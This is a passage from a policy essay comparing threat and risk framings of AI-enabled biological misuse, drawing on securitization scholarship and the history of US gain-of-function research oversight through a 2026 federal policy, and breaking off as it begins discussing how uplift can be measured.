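Suppose researchers give a harmless laboratory task to two groups of people with no training in biology, and only one group can consult a new AI model. That group finds and fixes most of the faults that stop the procedure from working, while the other gets stuck. Everyone accepts that the model gives novices useful help with laboratory troubleshooting.

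To securitize this finding, a president would have to go beyond it and claim that terrorists want this help, that the state's survival is in danger, and that the response can't wait for Congress. Nobody in the study wanted to hurt anyone, and fixing a harmless procedure is much less serious than destroying a country. The remedy would be an order to seize the model without the usual legal process, and the president and the security agencies would be responsible for carrying it out.

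The enemy could also be a rival state. A report on AI and biology from Harvard's Belfer Center says the United States must preserve its lead over strategic competitors in both fields. A president who adopted that goal might keep the model available at home and make the research behind it secret, which would do little to stop a domestic terrorist from asking the model questions.

A standards agency could riskify the same finding without naming an attacker. It would say that a shortage of practical skill has been one of the barriers to misuse and that the model has lowered that barrier. The remedy would be a lasting programme. The developer would block detailed help with the most dangerous procedures, starting some way below the level at which experts are sure harm becomes possible, and would test each new model again. DNA companies would screen orders, in case someone got the help elsewhere.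 Health authorities would improve disease monitoring, in case the screening failed. They would all share responsibility, which is a practical weakness because each could assume that another barrier would hold.

In ordinary politics, the finding would start a debate about benefits and harms. Troubleshooting help is valuable to a student whose experiment keeps failing, or to a small hospital laboratory with no specialist to call. The Belfer Center describes substantial medical benefits, such as faster drug discovery and individualized cell therapies, and security risks that it considers equally severe. A legislature, advised by the regulator that normally deals with laboratories, might leave the model alone, make its developer liable for certain harms, or limit detailed help to verified researchers if the gain in safety seemed worth the loss to science. The legislature would be responsible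 for the balance it chose, and companies, patients and scientists would lobby it.

Some of these remedies overlap. A standards agency might also want to limit detailed help to verified researchers, and nobody could tell from the rule alone which framing had produced it. The framings would differ in what it took to relax the rule. In ordinary politics, evidence of large new medical benefits could be enough. Under a risk framing, the agency would want to know whether the conditions that make harm possible had changed, for instance because DNA screening had become much more reliable. If a president had imposed the rule as an emergency measure, it would last until someone with the authority declared that the threat had passed.

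## The argument for a risk framing and whether it keeps out emergency measures

People who recommend a risk framing usually want to avoid rules that stay in force until whoever imposed them lifts them. If officials never present AI-enabled biological misuse as a threat to survival, they have a weaker excuse for seizing models or reading users' conversations. The argument has four premises.

1. Officials who describe the danger as a threat encourage rivalry between states and make it easier to break rules.
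2. Officials who describe it as a risk can still secure serious action.
3. A risk framing keeps evidence in charge, because people have to show which conditions make harm possible and whether those conditions have changed.
4. A risk framing keeps out emergency politics.

The argument for a risk framing has to include serious action, because otherwise it would amount to advice to worry less. Its claim about evidence depends on how well anyone can measure the danger. The claim that a risk framing keeps out emergency measures matters most, and it doesn't follow from the claim about threats. Threat language and risk language could both lead to emergency measures, and then officials would gain very little by switching from one to the other.

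The idea that a risk framing allows serious action has decent support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists from universities, industry and government. They disagreed about how soon and by what route AI might enable an attack, but agreed on layered defences that could start at once without breaking any rules. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from AI, wrote in a paper for the meeting that policymakers must "neither be complacent nor hyperbolic".

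Serious action can still be ineffective. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of BioWatch, an American programme for detecting the release of a pathogen in a city. Naturally occurring microbes often set it off, and the false alarms undermined trust in it.

Ordinary politics may also be limited in how much control it can impose on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that many proposals for governing AI need no securitization. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and drug and aircraft makers already have similar duties. But they think a government or an international agency would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability. In biology, fairly modest controls may already be beyond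 ordinary politics, because nobody can recall an open-weight design tool that people have already downloaded. A government could use ordinary law to make developers withhold future tools, but it would have to search private computers to remove copies of those already released.

### Twenty-five statements about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also make the fullest version of the argument, although for AI in general rather than for biology. The 25 statements they analysed came from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They drew up a list of codes, or labels for passages of text, from securitization theory and added others after a first reading, for a total of 30. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

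The sharpest contrast is between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and Biden's executive order. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times.

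Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain the difference mostly by each institution's job. People on a national security commission look for adversaries, while people who run federal departments look for things to regulate. They also considered whether the party in power explained it, since most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They left the question open, partly because some of Trump's own orders on AI read more like risk management.

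They recommend that governments move AI away from threat framings and towards risk framings, and eventually into ordinary policymaking. They worry that a permanent sense of crisis justifies surveillance and draws money away from other priorities. They also expect states that see AI as a contest to militarize it and to take less care. In an extreme case, one state might attack another's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. Some of this is plausible. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence.

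The coding shows that American institutions talk about AI in different ways, but it doesn't test any of these worries. Finding out whether talk of risk leads to more cooperative policy would require tracking and comparing what governments did after each document.

Word counts can also reflect a document's subject rather than its framing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells included a 2020 briefing on AI and national security from the Congressional Research Service, which writes non-partisan reports for Congress. "Militarization" accounted for 43.7% of the briefing's codings, about four times the share in the commission's report. They interpret this as a stronger focus on immediate threats. A simpler explanation is that a briefing about military uses of AI will contain many military words.

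The counts of codes that appeared together separate the two framings less clearly than the comparison of two documents does. "Regulation" appeared beside "risk" 66 times and beside "threat" only 7 times, so it is a fairly good sign that a writer is using a risk framing. But "militarization" appeared beside roughly 2.4% of the "risk" codings and 2.9% of the "threat" codings, so military language is a poor sign that a writer is not using a risk framing.

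The most awkward text in the collection is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. The statement uses the word "risk", not "threat", but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed it as threat-based, with humanity as the referent object. They reasoned that it invokes extinction, calls for urgent action, and puts AI beside nuclear war, which governments have long treated as a matter for exceptional measures.

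They were right to consider more than the word itself. Still, the signatories named no enemy, proposed no measure and asked nobody to break a rule. They also had no emergency powers to use, so by the stricter test their statement was at most a request that someone else securitize AI.

A second text makes the classification seem less reliable. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers from several countries, warned in 2024 of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed that statement as risk-based because the scientists went on to recommend research and international governance. Much the same claim about the end of humanity therefore counts as a threat in one text and a risk in another, depending on the proposed remedy. Sorting statements by remedy is probably right, but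 it takes judgement, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't report having a second person sort the texts independently.

### When threat language helps

The example Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take from biology complicates their recommendation. Suppose a government decides that AI-assisted biological weapons threaten its national security, so it makes developers limit what their models can do in biology or tightens the screening of DNA orders. It does this to protect itself, but other countries become safer too, because preventing an outbreak also prevents it from spreading across borders.

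Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find the same pattern in the history of biological weapons. The United States gave up its own programme to make such weapons less likely to spread to its adversaries, and the danger of biological attack fell worldwide. States first dismantled programmes out of national self-interest and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. From cases like these, they conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whom it is meant to protect than on how people describe the threat and which measures they choose.

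So the premise about rivalry depends on whom a government names as the enemy. Naming another state will probably encourage an arms race, but if the government names terrorists, its rivals may agree, because none of them wants small groups to have weapons that only states could once build. Still, a government that talks mainly about terrorists could also believe that other states are using AI to improve biological weapons, and Chaudhry warns that this belief could lead states to start an arms race.

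Officials can also combine a risk framing with rivalry. Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, studied the European Union's AI policy as a case of riskification. He had to add international engagement to the three elements he took from Corry, because policymakers increasingly treat AI and its risks as matters of geopolitical competition. The EU built a comprehensive law around categories of risk, yet the President of the European Commission still spoke of Europe's place in a global race.

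### The case for making survival the issue

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) starts instead from the worry that governments don't treat the gravest dangers as security problems at all. He means dangers of human origin that could cause the collapse of civilization or human extinction. He defines security as protection from threats to the survival of something, so these dangers are security problems as clearly as an invasion is.

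Sears doesn't want to hand threats against humanity to existing security institutions. National security protects the state, and he thinks that applying it to these threats could make them worse. Human security, a framework that puts the safety of individuals first, also has serious limits. His alternative, existential security, takes humankind as the referent object and its survival as the core value. States and global institutions would provide the protection and plan across generations.

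Sears's challenge to the risk framing is mostly about priority. Someone who manages a risk accepts that it will compete with others for money and attention, and a programme that runs for decades can lose a little of both every year. A claim about survival takes priority over other concerns. Sears wants the urgency of securitization without most of its usual methods. The measures he proposes include mutual restraint between states and greater resilience, and either would fit comfortably in a programme of risk management.

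Sears's later work gives a reason to doubt that he can have it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that Sears found in his 2023 doctoral dissertation that great powers sometimes have room to agree when talk of humanity's survival prevails. When national security prevails, each puts its own power first, and he considered this the main reason past attempts to securitize dangers to humanity had failed. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, discusses this problem for nuclear weapons and suggests that one way out would be to restore relations between the great powers under a "common security" arrangement. That may be correct, but it makes existential security a distant prospect, while DNA companies can start screening orders well before the United States and China reconcile.

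Replying to Sears in *Existential security*, Tom Hobson and Corry (2023) credit him with making explicit what other writers on human extinction had left vague. But they object that he assumes security works the same way at any scale. The familiar practices of security, such as keeping secrets, identifying enemies and letting rulers decide on exceptions, developed around sovereign states. Declaring humanity the thing to be protected may extend these practices to the whole planet. The protectors would probably come from states that are already powerful, and could pass off their own interests as everyone's.

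Sears's framework is built around survival, but a biological attack could kill two million people without endangering civilization or the species. The framework either leaves out such an attack or gives people a reason to exaggerate it. A risk framing covers both an attack that kills thousands and one that might kill billions, because much the same conditions make both possible.

### Exceptions in the name of risk

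The idea that a risk framing keeps out emergency politics has attracted the most serious criticism. William Clapton, an international relations scholar at UNSW Sydney, argued in 2020 that people can use risk to justify exceptional measures. He extended the argument in a book about Donald Trump's travel ban and border wall, where he argues that a logic of risk, which he calls "riskisation", underpinned the administration's whole approach to immigration and national security.

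The first US travel ban, in January 2017, barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering for 90 days. It covered surgeons and grandmothers, and no official had to show that any of them was dangerous. They were barred because an attacker might be among the citizens of those countries. A border wall also stops people regardless of whether they are dangerous. If policies like these count as managing the conditions of harm, a risk framing does little to keep out exceptional measures.

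Carafano (2017), defending the policy in *Trump's New Travel Ban Is Standard Security Policy*, wrote that the United States had largely followed a "risk-based" approach to travel since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that not much had changed. His article unintentionally gives Clapton's argument some support, because describing the policy as risk-based made a fiercely disputed measure sound like routine administration.

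But Fermor and Holland (2020) saw a threat framing in the same ban. In *Security and polarization in Trump's America*, they analysed 1,165 official, opposition and media texts from the period, and they describe the executive order as close to an ideal example of a securitizing speech act. Its title referred to protecting the nation from "foreign terrorist entry", so it identified an enemy, a referent object and a reason for extraordinary measures. They also judge that the move failed, because opponents countered with a persuasive story in which the ban endangered an America that welcomed refugees. Trump also turned to emergency politics to pay for the wall, declaring a national emergency in 2019 after Congress refused the sum he wanted.

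Trump's policies therefore don't settle whether a risk framing keeps out emergency measures. They combined a category of risky people with a named enemy, and nobody can tell from the result which of the two caused it.

Aradau and van Munster (2007) make a more damaging case in *Governing terrorism through risk* by explaining how risk management could produce exceptions by its own reasoning. They begin with insurance, in which an insurer identifies a danger, reduces it where possible and spreads the remaining cost among many people. This works when the insurer can estimate how often losses happen and when money can make up for them. Catastrophic terrorism meets neither condition, because nobody knows how likely it is and the damage can't be repaired.

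Governments responded, in their account, by adding precaution to the older methods. The idea came from German environmental law in the 1970s and reached its best-known form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. Aradau and van Munster think that precaution against terrorism rests on four lines of reasoning:

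- No level of risk is acceptable.
- Officials should plan for the worst case.
- The burden of proof moves from the state to the people it suspects.
- Some damage is so serious and irreversible that officials have to prevent it at all costs.

Together these can lead a government to adopt extreme measures. If no risk is acceptable and anyone might be an attacker, surveillance has to cover everyone, since the men who bombed London in July 2005 had seemed unexceptional beforehand. If the state no longer has to prove guilt, it can detain people indefinitely on very little evidence. Aradau and van Munster cite press reports that the evidence against suspects in Britain's Belmarsh prison might consist of a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. They also quote Tony Blair, then prime minister, who defended the Iraq war in 2004 by asking whether his critics would "prefer us to act, even if it turns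 out to be wrong". Critics' demands for better evidence failed because the policy was to act without it.

AI-enabled biological misuse also involves uncertainty and irreversible damage, the two features that ruled out ordinary insurance. Suppose a regulator decides that no help to an attacker is acceptable, and tells developers to assume the most skilled attacker and the most capable model. Because a company can't know which of its users is an attacker, the regulator asks users to show that their questions are innocent. A biologist who can't do so quickly enough loses her account, and the company passes her name to the police. She has had to prove that she isn't a terrorist, even though each step sounded like ordinary caution and no one mentioned the survival of the state or asked for emergency powers.

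### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

Hobson and Corry fear something similar on a larger scale. People can demand that an emergency aimed at a threat end once the threat is gone, but the conditions that make harm possible are everywhere and never go away completely. If officials give those conditions the priority they used to give threats, Hobson and Corry expect a politics of "total risk-security" that could reach into everything. The warning is striking because Corry's earlier work carefully separated risk from security.

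Their main example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Almost nobody would want to use one, but among billions of people a few would, and the police would have to stop all of them.

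Bostrom concludes that a civilization in this position could make itself safe only with far more preventive policing and much stronger global governance than exist today. To show what this might involve, he describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for signs of forbidden work. An AI system that let anyone make a pandemic pathogen would be a black ball of this sort.

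Hobson and Corry see in Bostrom's paper a path to "pre-emptive global micro-policing". This is a little harsh on Bostrom, who treats the vulnerability as a hypothesis and acknowledges that such powers would themselves be dangerous. He offers a reason to build them, which other reasons could outweigh. But his reasoning supports their point. His argument depends on dangerous abilities having become easy to acquire and doesn't require an enemy. He looks for the conditions that make disaster possible, finds that they include people's freedom to work unobserved, and considers removing that freedom. This is second-order security politics in Corry's sense, and it leads to a measure more drastic than most emergencies have produced.

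### When a risk framing does keep emergency measures out

Defenders of the risk framing can reply that each of these cases also contains a threat. The travel ban named foreign terrorists, the detentions were part of what governments called a war, and Bostrom writes about the devastation of civilization, which is clearly a claim about survival. On this view, all of them are securitizations expressed in the vocabulary of risk, and a true risk framing wouldn't have led to them.

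This argument has some merit, but it can easily become circular. If people reclassify every risk framing that leads to emergency measures as a threat framing, then risk framings keep out emergency measures by definition, and officials can learn nothing from the claim. Someone deciding how to describe AI-enabled misuse needs to know beforehand what a description is likely to lead to.

A better reply specifies at the start which kind of risk framing it defends. The problem in Aradau and van Munster's cases was largely a refusal to accept any risk, which riskification doesn't require. A developer that sets a safety margin accepts that some danger remains on the safe side of it. Once officials admit this, they can no longer justify a measure by saying that it might prevent an attack, because almost any measure might. They have to say how much it would help and what its drawbacks are.

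Stern argues in *Precaution against Terrorism* that measures based only on the worst case can create new dangers, so officials should assess all the risks that a measure would affect, including those it would increase. In the United States, health and environmental precautions had to pass a review that could improve or reject them, but counterterrorism and national security measures did not. This suggests a different reading of the history that Aradau and van Munster tell. Precaution began in environmental law, and environmental regulators have used it for decades to restrict chemicals and fishing without detaining anyone. Officials then applied it to counterterrorism without the reviews.

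The comparison isn't perfect, since a polluting factory doesn't hide or adapt as a terrorist does, and courts are used to regulators telling companies what to do. Measures against AI-enabled misuse apply to both organisations and individuals. Rules about models, laboratories and DNA orders apply mainly to organisations, and it is reasonable to make an organisation show that its product is safe, as drug companies have to. Rules about users apply to individuals, and a person who has to prove her innocence loses the presumption of innocence, which a company doesn't lose by having to show that its product is safe.

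Aradau and van Munster themselves describe a response to terrorism that stayed within ordinary politics. After the 2001 attacks, insurers decided they could no longer cover terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law that had the government share the losses until the private market recovered. The danger was as uncertain and as frightening as the one that led to Guantánamo Bay, but legislators treated it as a question of who would pay for the losses, and they gave the law an end date. Congress has renewed the law several times since, so even ordinary temporary measures can be hard to end.

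A risk framing makes emergency measures harder to justify if officials accept that some danger will remain, count the harm their own measures do, keep the burden of proof on the state when a person's liberty is at stake, and let someone outside the agency overrule them. Under these limits, officials can't appeal to survival or a lack of time, the two usual justifications for emergency powers. Without these limits, a risk framing offers little protection against emergency measures and may even help justify them by making an exception look like ordinary procedure.

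Officials could apply this test to a proposal before adopting it. A law that makes DNA companies screen orders and lets customers appeal refusals would pass. An order requiring AI companies to give the security services every conversation about pathogens would fail, even if it were called a risk management framework, because it treats every user as a suspect and gives them no way to object.

Even the conditional version covers only emergency measures. A legislature could authorise monitoring of those conversations after a full debate, with no emergency and no end date. Lingevičius cites research on Frontex, the EU's border agency, which found that talk of risk helped the EU avoid openly securitizing its borders while "incremental normalization" took place instead. The limits also might not hold after a real attack or a bad enough scare, and a risk framing has already collapsed in virology.

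## Gain-of-function research as a precedent

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it raises little concern, but a small part could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread between people. American scientists and officials have argued about that part for more than twenty years, mostly in terms of risk. Kelle and Dando divide the debate into three episodes and classify the first two as riskification and the third as threatification, their term for securitization in the original sense.

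### The Fink report and the advisory board

The first episode began with two acts of terrorism, the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo and the anthrax letters of 2001. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, then set up a committee under the biologist Gerald Fink to reduce the danger of biological attack without holding back biotechnology. Most of the 17 members came from biotechnology and the life sciences, and the rest from fields such as law and the military.

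The committee's 2004 report used some language about threats, quoting a former intelligence official's warning that the new biology would help terrorists and "other evildoers" to cause destruction. But the committee played down the danger of three published virology experiments that had worried the press and defence experts. It argued that publishing two of them had usefully alerted other scientists. For the third, it said that informed scientists had known of the possibility since 1981.

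The committee's remedies were mild. It named seven classes of experiment that deserved review, such as work that might make a vaccine ineffective, and assigned the review to research institutions' existing biosafety committees. Journals would decide for themselves whether a paper was too dangerous to publish. The committee also asked professional societies to teach scientists about misuse. According to Kelle and Dando, the societies still haven't done this systematically.

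One recommendation led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board proposed a framework whose first principle made "unfettered progress and communication of science" the default. Under the framework, the scientist in charge of a project would be the first to judge whether anyone could misuse it.

Kelle and Dando call this a weak riskification, and even that may overstate it. The board presumed that research could proceed unless there was a good reason to restrict it, rather than starting from a margin of safety. That approach is closer to ordinary politics.

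### The influenza papers and the funding pause

The second episode began when two teams with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. The advisory board first recommended that journals publish the papers with some details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), this compromise proved unworkable, and the board had to choose between full publication and none. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. The virologists voluntarily suspended similar work for most of 2012.

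The government responded with rules for research it funded. A 2012 policy covered work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2013 the health department set seven conditions for funding experiments like the two on H5N1. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces these rules and their successors. Epstein considers the first condition the most important. It allowed scientists to make only viruses that might also evolve naturally, and he calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, making it creates a danger without preparing anyone for a real outbreak.

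In 2014 a series of mistakes at government laboratories changed the debate. Dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, the agency accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health. The White House then paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials left open the possibility that some experiments should never go ahead.

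The pause led to two years of meetings by the advisory board and the National Academies, and then to a 2017 framework under which federal reviewers weighed a project's risks and benefits before the government funded it. A broader policy in May 2024 still applied only to government-funded research, and it dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Epstein objects that a scientist could now argue that an experiment's usefulness in a future pandemic justified the risk of causing one.

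Kelle and Dando classify the whole episode as riskification that was about as weak as the first, or weaker. The funding pause fits this classification even though it stopped research by decree, because nobody claimed that the country's survival was at stake, and a funder doesn't break any rule by declining to pay for something.

### Two weaknesses of the risk phase

The advisory board's mandate was to prevent deliberate misuse, but its discussions shifted towards accidents. Two scientists, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, described this shift in 2014. They wrote that reviewers had to calculate how likely someone was to attempt misuse in order to estimate its risk, and "such information is simply not always available". Accidents are easier to study because laboratories keep records of spills and infections. Critics of the research also wrote about risks rather than hostile intent.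 The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague, for example, asked for a rigorous, quantitative comparison of risks and benefits.

The drift from misuse to accidents mattered because the two dangers need different safeguards. Better ventilation and training make an accident less likely, but they don't stop a terrorist from reading a published paper. The board gave up on misuse largely because it wanted to calculate the risk, but it could have restricted the most sensitive details as a standing precaution, however little it knew about terrorists' plans.

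The other weakness was that hardly any research reached the reviewers. Epstein counts only four projects that went through the special oversight frameworks. In Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024), he says that the extra review was meant to be rare, since applying it to every proposal "would just strangle science", but that four in seven years was far fewer than he had expected.

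Epstein doubts that the low count means scientists were avoiding dangerous work, because surveys of biosafety professionals suggest that far more of it was under way. More likely, the definitions were too narrow, or scientists and their institutions failed to recognise the dangerous work they were doing. Either would be a serious fault in a system that relied on scientists to report their own work.

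### COVID-19 and the order of May 2025

Elected politicians took a larger part in the third episode. In 2022 Congress passed a law that let the White House science office set rules for all recipients of federal research money. Attention then turned to Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared and which had a large bat coronavirus research programme, some of it with American funding. In 2020 a group of scientists had concluded that the virus did not come from a laboratory. Others reopened the question, and Kelle and Dando think there is too little public evidence to settle it.

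At a Senate hearing in June 2024, witnesses argued for both explanations. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright testified that the evidence pointed to a research accident and that NIH had supervised the work badly. He and Senator Mitt Romney agreed that scientists could not be left to regulate themselves and that the rules needed the force of law. The next month, Senator Rand Paul introduced a bill to control funding for risky research.

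On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. In it, he blamed "insufficient levels of oversight" under the previous administration and warned of "widespread mortality" and damage to national security. As the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains, Trump told officials to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. That policy had been due to take effect on 6 May.

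Kelle and Dando classify this episode as threatification because the president presented the research as an immediate danger that called for drastic action. They are right that the discussion changed. Scientists had dominated it earlier, but now the White House set its terms and treated scientists as a possible cause of the last pandemic.

By the stricter test, though, the order comes close to a securitizing move but falls short of a completed securitization. Trump warned of mass death and a weaker country, but did not quite claim that the country might cease to exist. The order's measures were harsh but mostly ordinary, since presidents routinely tell agencies what to fund and the White House had used much the same instrument in 2014.

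### What became of the order

NIH acted quickly on the interim measures and suspended funding for the research it had identified in June 2025. But by mid-September, Reason (2025) reported, the deadlines had passed with no permanent policy, and there were signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. Kelle and Dando, writing before the policy appeared, were unsure whether the threat framing would last or produce the change Trump wanted.

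The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that only might have such a result goes to a new independent review body. The scientist and the institution must supply a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

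The order was full of threat language, but the policy it led to contains a good deal of risk management. Its drafters describe it as a move from lists of pathogens to "a risk-based approach", and the government has to review it at least every four years. As NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya (2026) used both vocabularies to announce it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calling it an "explicit prohibition" on research that endangers American lives and a "comprehensive, risk-based framework". Even the prohibition leaves room for judgement, because a footnote requires officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the potential harm.

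The policy also addresses some of the earlier weaknesses. Scientists still make the first judgement about their own work, but each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report nothing dangerous. These audits could show whether a count as low as Epstein's results from safe research or poor reporting. The body must include experts in law enforcement and national security, and applicants must consider the risks from information as well as from physical accidents. Both requirements should make deliberate misuse harder to overlook.

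Scientists' reactions were mixed. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*, quotes Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was much harsher, saying that the administration saw scientists, rather than disease, as the enemy. She added that researchers often can't predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

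The interim suspension has probably had more effect so far than the policy. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were to stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and didn't use pathogens directly.

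The suspension lasts until agencies issue their own guidance and the review system is in place. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, which fall in November 2026 and January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still showed the research as paused. By then the suspension, meant to cover a gap of 120 days, had lasted about seventeen months.

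### Whether weak oversight caused the shift

Kelle and Dando give two reasons why threatification replaced the risk framing. First, politicians with real authority took over a debate that scientists had dominated. Second, more people came to believe that scientists, rather than nature, had caused the pandemic, which gave the politicians someone to blame.

The history also supports the simpler explanation that oversight was weak and people eventually noticed. Trump's order gave weak oversight as a reason, and others shared that view. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023), commenting on possible changes to the rules, warned officials not to let concern about burdens on scientists lead them to undervalue protecting the public. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein et al., 2025) proposed an independent body four months before the order. *How Virologists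 Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, blames the scientists for keeping the debate within their own circle for years and argues that they have to face up to their failures.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes emails in which NIH's review committee informally vetted the American-funded Wuhan proposal. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group and a severe critic of this research, so its account warrants some caution, but informal vetting would fit with Epstein's count.

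But weak oversight alone can't explain the timing. Oversight was weak in 2007 and arguably weaker in 2014, when accidents at government laboratories made its failings public, and officials responded with a pause and a long consultation. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that the government had re-examined and revised the framework repeatedly for more than twenty years. The Biden administration still chose risk management in its 2024 policy, although it knew about COVID-19, the dispute over Wuhan and the shortage of reviewed projects. A different president took another approach a year later, with much the same evidence.

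The two explanations fit together fairly well. New political actors and a new target for blame explain why the change came in 2025 and as a presidential order. Weak oversight explains why the old system had so few convincing defenders. If NIH had reviewed several hundred projects and refused some of them, Trump might still have signed the order, but it would have been harder to justify as a response to neglect.

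This judgement is about one country, and a comparison could overturn it. Some other governments that went through the same pandemic had also relied on scientists to supervise themselves. If they kept their risk framings, American politics would look like the more important cause. If several abandoned self-regulation under quite different leaders, there would be a stronger case that weak oversight was the cause. Kelle and Dando studied only the United States, though they expect its new approach to affect countries that work closely with it.

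### How far the case carries over to AI

An AI company that tests its own model for dangerous biological abilities is in much the same position as a virologist who decides whether her own proposal needs extra review. Both know the work better than any outsider, and both lose something if they find a risk. Both also struggle to estimate how many people want to cause harm, so their attention may shift to what they can measure, which was accidents in virology and could be a model's scores on biology tests in AI.

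AI companies could also be blamed quickly. Congress and the president acted on gain-of-function research while the origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute, without proof that scientists had caused the pandemic. After a serious biological attack, a plausible report that the attacker had used a chatbot might be enough to discredit years of company evaluations, particularly if outsiders had never been able to check them.

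But the parallel is weaker on blame. If a laboratory accident started the pandemic, scientists caused it directly. In a deliberate attack, the attacker would be the direct cause, and the AI company would have helped make the attack possible. Some of the anger would go to the attacker, which might spare the companies. Having an attacker to blame might also make securitization easier, since a terrorist group or a hostile state is a more familiar enemy than a virologist.

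The companies also have more allies. Most voters would not notice if a few dozen virology projects stopped. But more than a billion people use AI, and investors and national security officials have strong reasons to keep developing it. The 2026 policy applies to purely computational biology only if a foreign entity of concern is involved, although it sets up a group to monitor AI in the field.

The most important difference is who funds the work. The federal government could halt much of the disputed virology by ending its funding, though the policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Private companies fund most advanced AI. The government has some influence as a customer, but a president who wanted to stop a model as abruptly as Trump stopped those 40 projects would need Congress, an existing law that applied, or emergency powers. Threat language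 that led mostly to the withdrawal of grants in virology would therefore create much more pressure, if used about AI, to set aside the rules that normally bind a president.

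## How far AI-enabled biological risk can be measured

The American advisory board on virology set misuse aside largely because it couldn't calculate how likely misuse was. People who study AI have the same problem, but they can draw on a growing number of experiments on how much help an attacker could get, which the board lacked. Supporters of a risk framing say that it keeps policy based on this kind of evidence. How well that works depends on which parts of the risk the experiments cover.

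### Attempts, success and harm

In the simplest breakdown, three quantities determine how many deaths to expect from biological attacks in a year:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it succeeds

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) treats each way an attack could happen as a scenario with a probability and a consequence, and pairs it with a second scenario in which the attacker also uses AI. AI adds to the risk if it raises the probability or the consequence without lowering the other by as much. Walsh also divides an attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. Help with a hard step could add a great deal of risk, while help with one that is already easy, such as having the idea, adds little.

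Uplift mainly affects the chance of success. It could also increase the number of attempts, since people who expect to fail often don't try. It could increase the number of deaths if AI helped experts design something worse than nature has produced.

Suppose a trial shows that AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%, and everyone accepts the result. The figures in the table are invented, and the three rows differ only in what people assume about attempts and deaths.

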